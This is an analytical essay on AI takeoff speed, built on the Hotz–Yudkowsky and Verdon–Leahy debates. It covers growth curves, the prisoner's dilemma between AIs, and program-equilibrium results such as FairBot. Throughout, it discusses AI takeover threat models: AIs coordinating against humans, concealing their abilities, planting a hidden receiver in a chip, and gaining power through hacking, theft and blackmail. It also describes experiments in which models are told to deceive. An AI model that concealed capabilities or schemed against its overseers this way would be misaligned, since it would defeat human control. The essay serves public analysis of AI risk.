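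The point about concealment is the most serious of these, since concealment would make experiments on weaker AI a poor guide to stronger AI. The point about Covid is less convincing, because even a slow, clumsy response does some good when the danger is slow too. Governments made many mistakes, but companies developed and tested vaccines in under a year, which they couldn't have done if the whole pandemic had lasted a week.

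Extra time might also help people defend themselves. Viewers of the debate developed this idea further than Hotz did. One argued that a superintelligence can't appear without a long line of earlier models, all of which its makers would still have. The makers could give these models narrow jobs, such as designing a chip, without revealing what the chip was for. They could also use the models to rewrite the world's software in forms that a computer can prove free of whole classes of error. Another viewer replied that an AI clever enough to design the chip could hide a radio receiver in it and take control later.

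Takeoff speed matters here. If the defenders' AI is six months behind and the whole rise to superintelligence happens in those six months, it is vastly weaker than the AI it faces. If the rise takes thirty years, a six-month lag is small, and the Stockfish example no longer fits. But the defenders must also be able to trust their AI, which requires some progress on alignment.

Yudkowsky's own account of the danger in 2021 also involved speed, at least partly. When he and Christiano compared AI with bioengineering, he summarized much of the threat as "AI hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". People can adjust a system only while they can still control it, and a slower takeoff would normally give them more time to do so.

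Hotz also said timing matters because it tells people when to shut AI down. Yudkowsky replied that nobody will know exactly when dangerous AI is about to arrive. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* agrees with Hotz that timelines are important but criticises him for never answering Yudkowsky's reply. Hotz seemed to reason that because the date is unknown, it must be decades away.

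### Refuting one step

Hotz argued as if Yudkowsky's case depended on a long series of predictions, so that refuting any one of them would show that people were safe. One LessWrong commenter partly defended this approach. He distinguished three positions: AI is safe, AI causes limited harm that people can contain, or AI kills nearly everyone. The last, in its usual form, requires an AI that has goals, keeps them stable, improves itself rapidly and has the means to kill. Refuting one of these requirements refutes that scenario, but it doesn't rule out limited harm.

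The logic is sound, because if each of the four requirements had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be 41%, and if any one were impossible, it would be zero. The reply to the commenter was that rapid self-improvement and stable goals aren't requirements. With only goals and means on the list, the same calculation gives 64%. Another point in the reply was that even goals aren't strictly necessary, because people should worry about anything they build that has the means to kill everyone.

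So Hotz could refute the foom scenario by refuting foom, but Yudkowsky's conclusion covers scenarios without it as well. The total chance of extinction is:

P(extinction) = P(fast) × P(extinction if fast) + P(slow) × P(extinction if slow)

Suppose someone thinks a fast takeoff is 90% likely, and puts the probability of extinction at 95% if takeoff is fast and 90% if it is slow. His overall probability of extinction is 94.5%. If Hotz convinces him that a fast takeoff is impossible, it falls only to 90%, so he has little reason to change his mind about the danger. The same argument should change the mind of someone who shares his other estimates but puts the risk from a slow takeoff at 20%, because his overall probability would fall from 87.5% to 20%.

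Yudkowsky reasoned like the first of these people. To change his mind, Hotz had to lower Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff. The sixteen doublings weren't enough, because they show only that the takeoff would be slow. Hotz also needed to show that people would use the time to align AI or defend themselves against it, or that some AIs would side with them.

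## Verdon's and Leahy's views on takeoff

Verdon, like Hotz, doubted that takeoff would be fast. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in late December 2023, about five weeks before Verdon's debate with Leahy came out, Fridman asked him whether one company might make a big leap in AI, keep the method secret and dominate the market. Verdon said he didn't know if he believed in fast takeoff. He thought progress would be "just one big exponential" rather than a "hyperbolic singularity", in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date.

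His reason was a feedback loop in which people, money and intelligence go into research, the research adds value to society, and that value attracts more people and money. He compared the process to Moore's law, the long-running pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

Verdon accepted that progress feeds on itself and doubted only that the feedback is strong enough to make growth explode by a particular date.

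### The two curves

Let x be the thing that grows, such as AI capability or economic output, and let k be a constant. In exponential growth, x grows in proportion to its size:

dx/dt = kx

The solution is x = e^(kt) if x starts at 1, and the doubling time is always ln 2 / k. In hyperbolic growth, x grows in proportion to its square:

dx/dt = kx²

Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls by k every year. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, 1/x reaches zero after ten years, and x = 1/(1 − 0.1t) becomes infinite.

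| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

The exponential doubles every 6.9 years. The hyperbola doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within ten years.

Verdon is surely right that no physical quantity becomes infinite, but this rules out very little. A quantity that followed the hyperbola until it was about 1,000 times its original size and then leveled off would never reach a singularity, but its last doubling would still have taken only three and a half days.

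Pure exponential growth can be just as alarming, because k can have any value. If k is 8.3 a year, x doubles every month and passes 1,000 in ten months. By then the hyperbola in the table has grown by only 9%, and it needs almost ten years to reach 1,000. Exponential progress has a constant doubling time, but that could be a decade or a week. Verdon gave no doubling time when he made the claim.

Economists and physicists who estimate such figures get startling results even without assuming a singularity. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* describes an estimate that an economy able to replicate itself with free labour would double its output roughly once a year, even on conservative assumptions and under heavy regulation. At that rate, output would rise about a thousandfold in ten years.

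### Which curve the feedback produces

Verdon's feedback loop could produce different growth curves. If the number of researchers grows in proportion to x and each remains equally productive, x grows exponentially. But Verdon listed intelligence among the inputs, along with people and resources. If a higher x also makes each researcher proportionally more productive, the growth rate of x is proportional to x squared, and growth is hyperbolic. Research may also get harder as people use up the easy discoveries, which would slow growth.

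A more general equation covers all of these cases:

dx/dt = kx^p

Growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1. The doublings get slower if p is lower, and the equation produces a singularity if p is even slightly higher. With p = 1.1 and k = 0.1, the singularity comes after 100 years, but the first doubling takes 6.7 years, compared with 6.9 for p = 1. Nobody could distinguish the two curves from early data, so a history of steady doublings, as with Moore's law, is weak evidence that the doubling time will stay constant once AI does much of the research.

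### Why the shape of the curve matters to Verdon

Fridman asked Verdon about monopoly, and Verdon mostly kept to that subject. He considers the concentration of AI in the hands of a few companies and the government one of the biggest existential risks. He wants open-source AI to stay "not too far behind" the leading companies so that no company can dominate everyone else.

Under exponential growth, if open-source AI stays six months behind the leader, the ratio between them never changes. With a doubling time of 6.9 years, the leader is always 5% ahead. Under the hyperbola in the table, the same lag leaves the leader 10% ahead after five years and at six times the open-source level after 9.9 years. If Verdon is right about the shape of the curve, a company can't increase its relative advantage just by staying six months ahead.

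But the ratio also depends on the doubling time. If AI doubles in capability every month, a six-month lag makes the leader 64 times as capable. A ratio that large, even if constant, would not reassure anyone who wants a balance of power.

The other part of Verdon's optimism also depends on time. He thinks that companies should be liable for what their AI does, and that customers will therefore choose reliable AI that does what they want. He compared this selection to how people turned wolves into dogs. Selection takes many rounds of deploying a system, finding its faults and replacing it. A gradual takeoff allows many rounds while people can still remove a bad system, but a takeoff of a few months allows very few.

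### Verdon's physical limits

Later in the interview, Fridman asked how far away a singularity is. Verdon again doubted that one would occur at a single point in time and gave physical reasons. One is the light cone, the region of space that anything leaving Earth can reach without travelling faster than light.

The light cone limits growth in the long run. It rules out even Verdon's exponential, if that is meant to continue for ever, because the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time. But this limit applies to a civilisation spreading between the stars. Light crosses the Earth in under a twentieth of a second, so its speed does little to slow a takeoff on Earth.

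Verdon's better argument came from his own work, nearly a decade of applying AI to the engineering of matter. He said that people on the other side expect AI to reach human level and then suddenly learn to manipulate matter at the nanoscale and assemble nanobots, which he said is much harder than they think. An AI needs many samples, either from nature or from a simulation that takes a lot of computation to make accurate enough. Learning enough about the world to predict and control it requires a minimum amount of computation and energy, and he thought this requirement "keeps things in check".

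This argument resembles Hotz's point about experiments, and it is more credible coming from someone with Verdon's experience. But the minimum energy is too small to matter. By Landauer's principle, one kilowatt-hour can erase about 10^27 bits at body temperature. Research is slow because instruments and materials are expensive and experiments take time, and better AI might reduce some of that expense and delay. The argument is also mainly about technologies that require new knowledge of matter, so it gives much less reason to expect slow progress in software or persuasion.

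### Leahy's chimps and hand axes

Leahy explains takeoff through human prehistory. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that has the thing humans have and chimps don't. Such a system would do more than predict the shapes of proteins well. It would invent AlphaFold if it met that problem for the first time.

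He then said that early humans with modern bodies made simple stone hand axes for about 70,000 years and developed little else. In his account, art and new kinds of tools appeared within the next 10,000 years or so, possibly starting with a single tribe in East Africa, even though human skeletons hadn't changed. Leahy suggested that the new thing was culture, or "memes", meaning ideas that people copy from one another. People can try out many ideas within one lifetime, which is much faster than brains evolve.

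Leahy called this a foom, meaning that a system that had made no progress for a long time suddenly became powerful. He was comparing it with the pace of evolution, so a foom in this sense can take 10,000 years. He also called the story wild speculation and warned that one odd rock from Africa could overturn it.

He expects AI to go through the same change much faster because it is entirely software. An AI can learn from everything people have written without taking the thousands of years they needed to work it out. It can also rewrite its own code, and the size of its brain isn't limited by the birth canal, as a human's is.

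This led him to expect sudden jumps in ability, which he called phase changes. The error rates of language models fall smoothly as the models get larger, but Leahy thought these curves hid the jumps that matter. A model may fail almost completely at a task, then succeed after a little more training or a modest increase in size. He described the smooth curve as a sum of thousands or millions of S-shaped curves, each for a different ability.

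If Leahy is right about this, he and Verdon could be describing the same process. A total can grow exponentially while each of its parts arrives abruptly. A jump may also come from how people score a task. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 50% of the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The model's skill at each step has improved steadily, but a user would see it go from almost always failing the task to usually completing it. This change would still matter if the task were designing better AI.

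### How fast Leahy thought it would be

In June 2023, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, Leahy described two ways takeoff might happen. AI systems might improve their own software, do their own science and quickly overwhelm humanity. Or they might become economically powerful and replace all human labour "in very, very short order". He said that humans may have taken a few hundred thousand years to overtake chimps, and that AI might overtake humans in two years.

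He also thought the danger begins before superintelligence. He imagined an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann that never sleeps and has no mercy, with 1,000 copies each working ten times as fast as a person. He thought these would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, broke this into smaller steps, in which the copies could plausibly earn a billion dollars, spend it on running another 100,000 copies, and then build an army of drones. No copy gets smarter in this scenario. It requires only money and computers, so it could happen quickly even if the AI had taken decades to reach von Neumann's level.

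Leahy was more cautious when he debated Hotz in 2023, on the same podcast that later hosted his debate with Verdon. Hotz asked whether there would be a "hard takeoff", meaning a fast one. Leahy said he didn't know but couldn't rule it out. He thought it unlikely, and could see it happening only if an AI found an algorithm that people had overlooked. The algorithm would have to be orders of magnitude better than any in use, needing only about a mobile phone's worth of computing power to reach human level. The machines to run it would then already be everywhere.

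Hotz agreed that this was conceivable, but a million-fold improvement would have shocked him. He said that algorithms and hardware have improved at similar speeds, citing methods for factoring large numbers, and that even a great discovery takes about ten years to turn into a product. That delay is a good objection to expecting rapid progress from a new superconductor, one of the examples they discussed. It is a weaker objection for an algorithm that runs on existing computers, because a program takes very little time to copy.

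Leahy mainly expected what he called a soft takeoff, and he again used chimps to illustrate it. Human brains are roughly three or four times the size of chimps' and built in much the same way, yet humans went to the moon. He admitted that Hotz might call this a hard takeoff. In January he had used a similar leap in prehistory as his example of a foom, so by "soft" he still meant a rapid change, probably one without the miraculous algorithm.

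### Whether his case for restrictions needs speed

Leahy's basic argument for restricting AI, like Yudkowsky's argument from the gap, doesn't depend on takeoff speed. It requires only that humans lose control of AI, whether quickly or slowly. He told Hotz that a capable AI will tend to seek power whatever its goal is, just as a chess player wants a queen more than a pawn without caring about queens for their own sake. Unless somebody solves the hard technical problem of making AI care about people, he argued, the AIs will compete and cooperate among themselves and leave humans out. He made the same argument on The Great Simplification (2025), where he expected the more intelligent species to win any contest for resources.

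Time still matters in Leahy's view because he thinks the technical problem is solvable. He told Hotz that a group of smart people might solve it in ten years, but that there was a deadline. On that estimate, there would be time to spare if AI took thirty years to become uncontrollable and enough people spent those years on alignment.

Takeoff speed also affects how strict the restrictions should be. Leahy wanted a temporary cap on the amount of computation anyone could use to train an AI, which Hotz thought was far too low. Leahy conceded that the arguments for a higher cap were reasonable. He defended the low one partly out of caution, since with all of humanity at stake he wanted a few years to understand the technology. He also argued that the methods behind GPT-3 and GPT-4 are about the crudest that work, so better methods might already produce something dangerous with the same amount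 of computation. This second argument assumes that a large jump is possible. If progress were certain to be gradual, governments could start with a high cap and lower it as AI got closer to being dangerous.

Leahy told Clearer Thinking that people can react to an exponential only too early or too late. Suppose a risk doubles every year and becomes unmanageable at 100. Five years earlier it is at about 3, and anyone who proposes drastic action looks foolish. He added that Covid had killed many people before governments responded, and that whenever AI passes a test, people decide they had meant a harder one.

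### Where they disagree about speed

Leahy warned about exponential growth, which Verdon found reassuring. Leahy also predicted in that interview that each two years would bring at least as much progress as the previous two, which is true of any exponential growth. The two men therefore agreed that progress compounds, and neither thought a takeoff of days or weeks was the most likely case.

Verdon and Leahy disagreed about whether there would be a sudden change when AI passes human level. Verdon expected none. He dislikes the term AGI because he sees human intelligence as one point in a very large space of possible intelligences. Leahy thought the step from chimp to human was a sudden change and that AI could take a similar step.

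They also disagreed about how much the physical world would slow AI down. Verdon thought the effort of gathering information would hold it back. Leahy thought AI could do enormous damage with what people already know, by breaking into computers, stealing money, blackmailing people or hiring them. Verdon may be right about nanobots, but that doesn't address Leahy's argument.

How far apart they were in years is harder to say. If a thousandfold increase in capability counts as leaving humans far behind, that takes ten doublings, or about twenty years at the historical Moore's law pace of about two years per doubling. Leahy's two years would require a doubling about every ten weeks. Verdon mentioned Moore's law only to illustrate the kind of growth he expected, so his "one big exponential" could also double every ten weeks.

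## How far the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate turned on takeoff speed

Hotz came to the debate to argue against a foom within ten years. He raised the subject right after the introductions and again in his closing statement, but in between he and Yudkowsky mostly discussed other topics. Some of these were unrelated to takeoff speed, and others depended on it, although neither man pointed this out.

The times in the table are estimates based on a viewer's timestamped notes. The recording is about 95 minutes long and the argument starts at 4:00, which leaves about 91 minutes. Each subject's time runs until the next subject begins, rounded to the nearest half-minute. "Explicit" means that the two men talked about how fast AI would improve or when it would arrive. "Hidden" means that they discussed another question whose answer depends on takeoff speed or is evidence about it. "Independent" means that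 they discussed a question whose answer would be much the same at any takeoff speed.

| Start | Subject | Minutes | Link to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | Whether AI on a server farm could "go critical" | 1 | Explicit |
| 5:00 | How large a gap would doom humanity | 1 | Independent |
| 6:00 | When AI will reach human level | 3 | Explicit |
| 9:00 | AlphaFold and the need for data | 2 | Hidden |
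| 11:00 | Why timing matters, and how fast is too fast | 5 | Explicit |
| 16:00 | International control of AI chips | 1.5 | Independent |
| 17:30 | Whether people with computers can keep up | 3.5 | Hidden |
| 21:00 | Corporations, Kasparov and Stockfish | 5.5 | Independent |
| 26:30 | Moons and suns, and whether AIs would unite | 3.5 | Hidden |
| 30:00 | Why an AI would want people's atoms | 2.5 | Independent |
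| 32:30 | Total computing power, and AI rewriting its own code | 7.5 | Hidden |
| 40:00 | Foom, time for alignment, and dates | 6 | Explicit |
| 46:00 | What would make AIs turn on people | 1 | Independent |
| 46:50 | Which targets AIs would fight over first | 3 | Hidden |
| 50:00 | The prisoner's dilemma and how AIs are built | 5 | Hidden |
| 55:00 | How minds come to have wants, and how rational AIs will be | 7.5 | Independent |
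| 1:02:30 | Nanobots | 4.5 | Hidden |
| 1:07:00 | Engineered diseases and human evolution | 6 | Independent |
| 1:13:00 | The Landauer limit, chimpanzees and AlphaFold again | 6 | Hidden |
| 1:18:45 | Exponential growth, and foom again | 3 | Explicit |
| 1:22:00 | Cooperation between AIs again | 5 | Hidden |
| 1:27:00 | Whether any of this would save people | 2 | Independent |
| 1:29:00 | Closing statements | 6 | Divided equally |

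The explicit exchanges take 20 minutes (22%), the hidden ones 42 (46%) and the independent ones 29 (32%).

The labels are less certain than the times. At 17:30, for example, Hotz said that people already put much of their ability into computers, so a person with a computer is well beyond a person without one. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all the ability is in the person for now. Hotz's point matters a great deal if takeoff lasts decades, because people's tools will improve along with the AIs they fear, but it hardly matters if takeoff lasts a week. The exchange therefore counts as hidden, though a stricter reader could say that it was simply about people and tools. If only evidence about how fast AI can improve counts as hidden, and everything about allies, rivals and cooperation counts as independent, the hidden share falls to 22%, the independent share rises to 56%, and the explicit share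 stays at 22%.

Hotz and Yudkowsky spent nine of the first twelve minutes explicitly discussing takeoff speed. They then left the subject for 24 minutes, and when they returned to it at 40:00, they mostly argued about what they had already agreed on.

### Had Yudkowsky given up foom?

At 40:00, Hotz and Yudkowsky were comparing humans with language models. Hotz said the comparison was important, but soon dropped it to claim that they agreed there would be no foom. Yudkowsky denied that he agreed and said only that foom wasn't a crux.

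They had the same disagreement at 1:18:45, while arguing about self-replicating machines. Yudkowsky said that once an AI had foomed, it obviously wouldn't stick with silicon. He was still assuming a foom, but Hotz kept saying they had agreed there wouldn't be one. Hotz repeated the claim in his closing statement at 1:29:00, for roughly the fifth time, and Yudkowsky again answered that he disagreed about foom but didn't think his conclusion depended on it.

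Takeoff speed was a crux for Hotz but not for Yudkowsky. Hotz said that an economy doubling every day would be scary, and if Yudkowsky had convinced him that a foom was coming, he would presumably have had to give up much of his optimism. Refuting foom wouldn't have changed Yudkowsky's mind.

This also explains why some viewers felt cheated. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* complains that the two men "glossed over too quickly" foom, and that Yudkowsky was wrong to think they didn't disagree about it. Yudkowsky had insisted that they did, so the writer seems to have confused "not a crux" with "not in dispute", much as Hotz did. The complaint about haste is fair, though. Hotz's case rested on a slow rise, and the most direct way to test it was to ask how he knew the rise would be slow. Yudkowsky did this at 44:15, when Hotz said there would be no superintelligence within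 ten years. Hotz agreed that prediction is hard, but cited his own 2015 forecast that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. That was a poor example, because driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. Hotz didn't set out his count of sixteen doublings in full until the following day, when Yudkowsky could no longer question him on stage.

Miessler had trouble saying what Hotz's main argument was. He settled on "we'll have time to adjust", meaning that if intelligence doesn't explode, people will have their own AIs to use for defence. He replied that GPT-4 came only a few years after GPT-2, and that very capable people were spending tens of billions of dollars to go further. Both points are evidence about speed, so he too treated speed as the central question in Hotz's case.

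Miessler largely agreed with Yudkowsky, but his one objection also depends on takeoff speed. He imagined somebody telling an AI agent to kill a political activist, and the agent renting a swarm of armed drones to do it. The public would be horrified, the police would hunt down everyone involved, and lawmakers would pass new laws within days. He hoped that such failures would be highly visible and come early enough to give people some time. For that to happen, AI that can kill a few people must appear well before AI that can kill everyone, which is likely in a gradual takeoff and much less likely in a fast one.

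At least one viewer had expected human-level AI within one to three years, but by the end of the debate he agreed with Hotz and thought ten years was closer.

### Why Hotz thought timing mattered

Hotz's first reason, at 11:00, was that people need to know when to shut AI down. Yudkowsky replied that nobody will know exactly when. His reply is about the date, which would matter less if takeoff were slow.

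Suppose governments need two years to agree on a shutdown and carry it out. If unmistakable warning signs appear ten years before people lose control, governments can wait for them without predicting the year. But if the signs appear only two months before, waiting is fatal, and the only safe course is to act before there is proof. So uncertainty about the date is a strong argument for stopping early only if warnings would come too late to use. Yudkowsky's 2021 argument about concealment gives some reason to expect such late warnings.

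At 14:00 Hotz took a different approach, saying that the economy's growth is mostly great and the real question is how fast is too fast. Yudkowsky asked what the growth was for. He thought growth in almost everything was good, but he was worried about weapons, viruses and computer chips. This is a good answer to Hotz's use of economic doubling times, because an economy could double every two years by building houses and growing food, or grow at 3% a year while its laboratories produced something lethal.

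Hotz's next reason, at 43:00, was that time would let people solve alignment, which Yudkowsky laughed off. Hotz later weakened this argument himself. At 1:22:00, he asked whether people would be safe if even a superintelligence couldn't solve alignment. Yudkowsky said that this would be a very strange universe and not the one they lived in. Hotz said they probably did live in it. If so, extra time can't help people solve alignment, though it could still help them prepare other defences or give them more years before anything goes wrong.

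Takeoff could also be slower if AIs are unable to solve alignment. At 52:00, Yudkowsky mentioned a case in which AIs are too weak to rewrite their own code but already have a motive to solve alignment. An AI in that position would have some reason not to help build a smarter successor, since the successor might not share its goals. Yudkowsky thought the case unlikely, and he and Hotz moved on without discussing how it would affect takeoff speed.

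Hotz also argued that politicians will ask for a date before they act, and that they are right to ask. He compared superintelligence in one year, in ten years and in a thousand. These call for different policies, and a government can't choose between them if it knows only that superintelligence will arrive eventually. Yudkowsky had said at 6:00 that the timing and order of new abilities are much harder to predict than where AI will end up, though he expected human-level AI within their lifetimes.

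Governments can prepare for superintelligence without knowing when it will arrive, just as they build flood defences without knowing the year of the flood. If the chance of superintelligence were 3% a year, the chance of its arriving within ten years would be about 26%, which is enough to justify a good deal of preparation. But governments do need a rough probability, and "within our lifetimes" is vague for that purpose. They also need to know what drawbacks the precautions would have. Yudkowsky wanted international control of AI chips, and said he would take whatever level of restriction he could get. Both men agreed at 16:00 that a body with this much power sounded terrifying. The worse the remedy is, the more it matters whether people need it now or in forty years, so Hotz had a strong case here.

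### The dispute Hotz called the crux

At 1:24:00, Hotz said they had found the whole crux, which was whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate with one another, not takeoff speed. If they can, they may unite against people. Hotz expected them to betray each other forever, which he thought was good news.

Hotz had been working towards this since 28:00, when he first questioned whether AIs would unite against humans. At 50:00, he asked how AIs made of large inscrutable matrices could ever cooperate. He meant neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. In his post the next day, he described the crux slightly differently, as whether AIs will look more like formal systems or like these inscrutable weights. He expected them always to look something like the weights. The two versions are connected, because an AI that can't read another AI's mind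 has no obvious way to check its promises. Yudkowsky didn't accept that superintelligences would be built like that, though he granted that almost any mind might look inscrutable to a human.

Yudkowsky thought that sufficiently smart minds would coordinate to avoid any fight that wasn't going to end in extermination. To see why this might be so, suppose two AIs both know that the first would win a war with 70% probability, that the fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, and that the winner would take the rest. On average, the first AI would get 56% of the original resources from war and the second would get 24%, so a peaceful split of 65% and 35% is better for both. But each must trust the other to keep to the split, and Hotz thought that they couldn't.

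His model for this was the prisoner's dilemma. Here it is with a common set of payoffs, where the first number in each pair goes to AI A and the second to AI B:

| | B cooperates | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A betrays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by betraying and 3 by cooperating. If B betrays, A gets 1 by betraying and nothing by cooperating. The same is true for B, so both betray and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Hotz wrote that each side wants to persuade the other to cooperate and then betray it, and "that's just how it works".

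*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that cooperation may become stable when a game repeats or is linked to other games. Suppose each AI cooperates until the other betrays it and then never cooperates again. An AI that betrays the other gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, while AIs that keep cooperating get 3 each per round. Continued cooperation therefore has the higher expected total if the chance of another round is above 50%.

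Hotz limited his claim to the one-shot game, so pointing to repeated games doesn't refute it. But AIs that share a planet would normally deal with one another many times, so we may learn little about them from the one-shot game. The important exception is a betrayal that destroys the other AI, because there is no later round in which anyone can punish the betrayal.

### Programs that read each other's code

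Yudkowsky believed that superintelligences could cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. He and Paul Christiano, his opponent on takeoff speed, co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014), which proves a theorem about such cooperation between programs that read each other's source code before they choose.

The simplest cooperative program of this sort cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but it is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change the first copy's behavior. Two programs also can't simply run each other to see what happens, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

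Barasz and colleagues used proofs instead. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and betrays otherwise. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that betrays it.

What FairBot does against another FairBot is less clear. Each searches for a proof about the other, and it seems just as consistent for both to find none and betray. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gives the answer. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

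1. If a proof of P exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true.
2. This follows directly from FairBot's code, so ordinary arithmetic can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P".
3. Löb's theorem states that whenever arithmetic can prove a sentence of that form, it can prove P itself.
4. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages.

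One objection viewers raised was that real computers can't search for ever. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses programs that stop after checking every proof up to a certain length. With a long enough limit, two programs that betray unless they find proof of cooperation will cooperate. Surprisingly, by the same logic, two that cooperate unless they find proof of betrayal will betray each other. Even for a simple case, in which the opponent always betrays, Critch and colleagues choose a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, to be sure that the proof fits. Checking all strings of that length one by one is infeasible, so a practical program would need a much cleverer way to search.

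Hotz knew about the 2014 result and wasn't impressed. He objected that the method can't work for programs in general, which is true because many programs are too complicated for anyone to prove much about them. But FairBot doesn't need to analyze every program. It defects against the ones it can't analyze, which gives other AIs a reason to be easy to analyze.

His objection about inscrutable networks is stronger, though it may not apply to the short negotiating programs that viewers proposed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, have since tried something similar by having language models write Python programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. Each program could read its opponent's code. The researchers told some models to cooperate honestly, some to deceive when it helped, and some only to score as highly as possible.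 They then calculated which types would spread in a population. Honest cooperation and deception could both survive in the prisoner's dilemma, but the pure score-maximisers took over in the coin game.

So a model that nobody can read can still write a strategy that others can read. The models were also fairly good at judging such code. In a separate test on 239 strategies, the best model predicted with 88% accuracy whether a program would keep cooperating for ten moves, even after the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the class names. That is far from proof, but AIs may not need it. If a partner cooperates seven times in eight, an AI that trusts it gets 2.6 on average from the payoffs above, against 1 when both betray. Such odds would be good enough for trade, but they might not be for a disarmament pact, where one mistake could mean destruction.

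These experiments don't address Hotz's objection that a negotiator wouldn't reveal its source code, because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assumed that each side sees the code the other really runs. Viewers thought of some ways to check that the code is genuine. Phones already contain a chip that can prove a device's identity without revealing its secret key. One viewer proposed a timing test, in which an AI sends another a program that should take 10 seconds on a particular chip and at least 20 on any simulation of that chip. An answer after 10.5 seconds suggests that the program ran on the real chip. Another idea was for two AIs to design a new AI together and watch each other build it. All of these need hardware that both sides understand and trust, and rival AIs would have good reasons to tamper with it.

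Even the 2014 paper supports Hotz on this point. Barasz and colleagues ask whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and answer "no, not yet". They had shown that such cooperation is possible in principle, but they call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code notably artificial. Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences would badly want to make it work and would be clever enough to find a way, which is plausible but unproven. Hotz's 99% confidence that they would fail seems too high, though, since his main argument was that he couldn't see how they would do it.

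Hotz also said that cooperation between AIs would imply a solution to alignment, which is too strong. Two companies can keep a contract for years, even if each would like to see the other go bankrupt, because each would lose more by breaking it. An AI would need to solve something like alignment to build a successor that shares its goals, but to make a deal hold, it only needs a partner that gains by keeping it.

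AIs might not need much trust to defeat people. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together despite deep suspicion of each other, and the Cold War began only after Germany had lost. In support of Hotz, one viewer described a similar sequence in which ten AIs agree to beat the humans and divide the spoils, then nine turn on the tenth, and the betrayals continue. If the AIs foresee this, perhaps they never form the alliance. But if they don't, or if each hopes to be among the last survivors, they defeat the humans before turning on each other.

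### How many AIs would there be?

A prisoner's dilemma needs at least two players who have something to gain and something to fear from each other. Whether superintelligent AIs will ever be in that position depends largely on takeoff speed, which is why the table classifies this dispute as hidden.

Suppose ten AI projects are in a line, each a month behind the one in front. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is only 30% ahead of the project in tenth place, so all ten have reason to bargain, form alliances and worry about betrayal. But if capability doubles every week, the leader is about 20 times as capable as the project in second place and even further ahead of the others, so it doesn't have to make a pact with any of them.

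A gradual takeoff is therefore more likely than a very fast one to produce many rivals of similar strength instead of a single winner. But a fast takeoff could still produce rivals if several projects crossed the threshold in the same week, and a slow race could still end with one winner through a merger or a government takeover. One viewer thought that AIs with no attachment to a separate self would merge, and that competing superintelligences were so unlikely that large parts of both men's arguments didn't matter.

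A single winner could also run a million copies of itself. The copies would probably cooperate far more easily than strangers, because they would start with the same goals and could recognise one another's code.

So Hotz's hope required a takeoff slow enough to leave many AIs competing, and no way for those AIs to trust each other. He argued for both in the debate but never said that the second depended on the first. If a fast takeoff left only one winner, his argument about the prisoner's dilemma would be irrelevant, even if it was right.

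Yudkowsky's position depended less on takeoff speed. When he talked about several suns working together, he accepted for the sake of argument a world with many superintelligences, which a gradual takeoff would favour, and he argued that people would lose there too. His argument doesn't need a foom if the AIs can cooperate, but if they can't, a foom would help it, because one dominant AI doesn't need allies. Takeoff speed should therefore have affected how much he relied on cooperation, even though it didn't change his conclusion.

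### Would rivalry protect people?

At 1:27:00, Patel asked why humans would be safe if AIs could never cooperate. Hotz replied that nature still exists alongside humans, and that AIs might like having people around. Neither reply has much to do with the prisoner's dilemma. Humans have left some nature intact, but they have also wiped out many species without meaning them harm, often while competing with each other for land.

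People might survive by playing the AIs off against one another, as small countries sometimes do with great powers. They would need something to offer, such as factories, electricity or legal control of territory. In a gradual takeoff, they would have plenty to offer at the start and less each year as machines took over the work. Some viewers also disagreed with Hotz because they thought the smarter AIs would be more likely to play humans off against each other.

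The theory of cooperating programs is discouraging on this point too. Barasz and colleagues preferred an improved version of FairBot, called PrudentBot, which also betrays any program that would cooperate no matter what. They defend this with the example of a cold. The virus could in theory mutate and put the patient in hospital, but nobody feels obliged to repay it for not doing so by infecting their friends, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what the patient decides. Humans can't read a superintelligence's code or predict its choices. If their behaviour doesn't depend on what it will do, it might treat them as people treat the virus, while cooperating with other AIs that can read its code. This was roughly the outcome Yudkowsky predicted. People might avoid it by letting readable programs negotiate for them, but they would need to be able to trust those programs.

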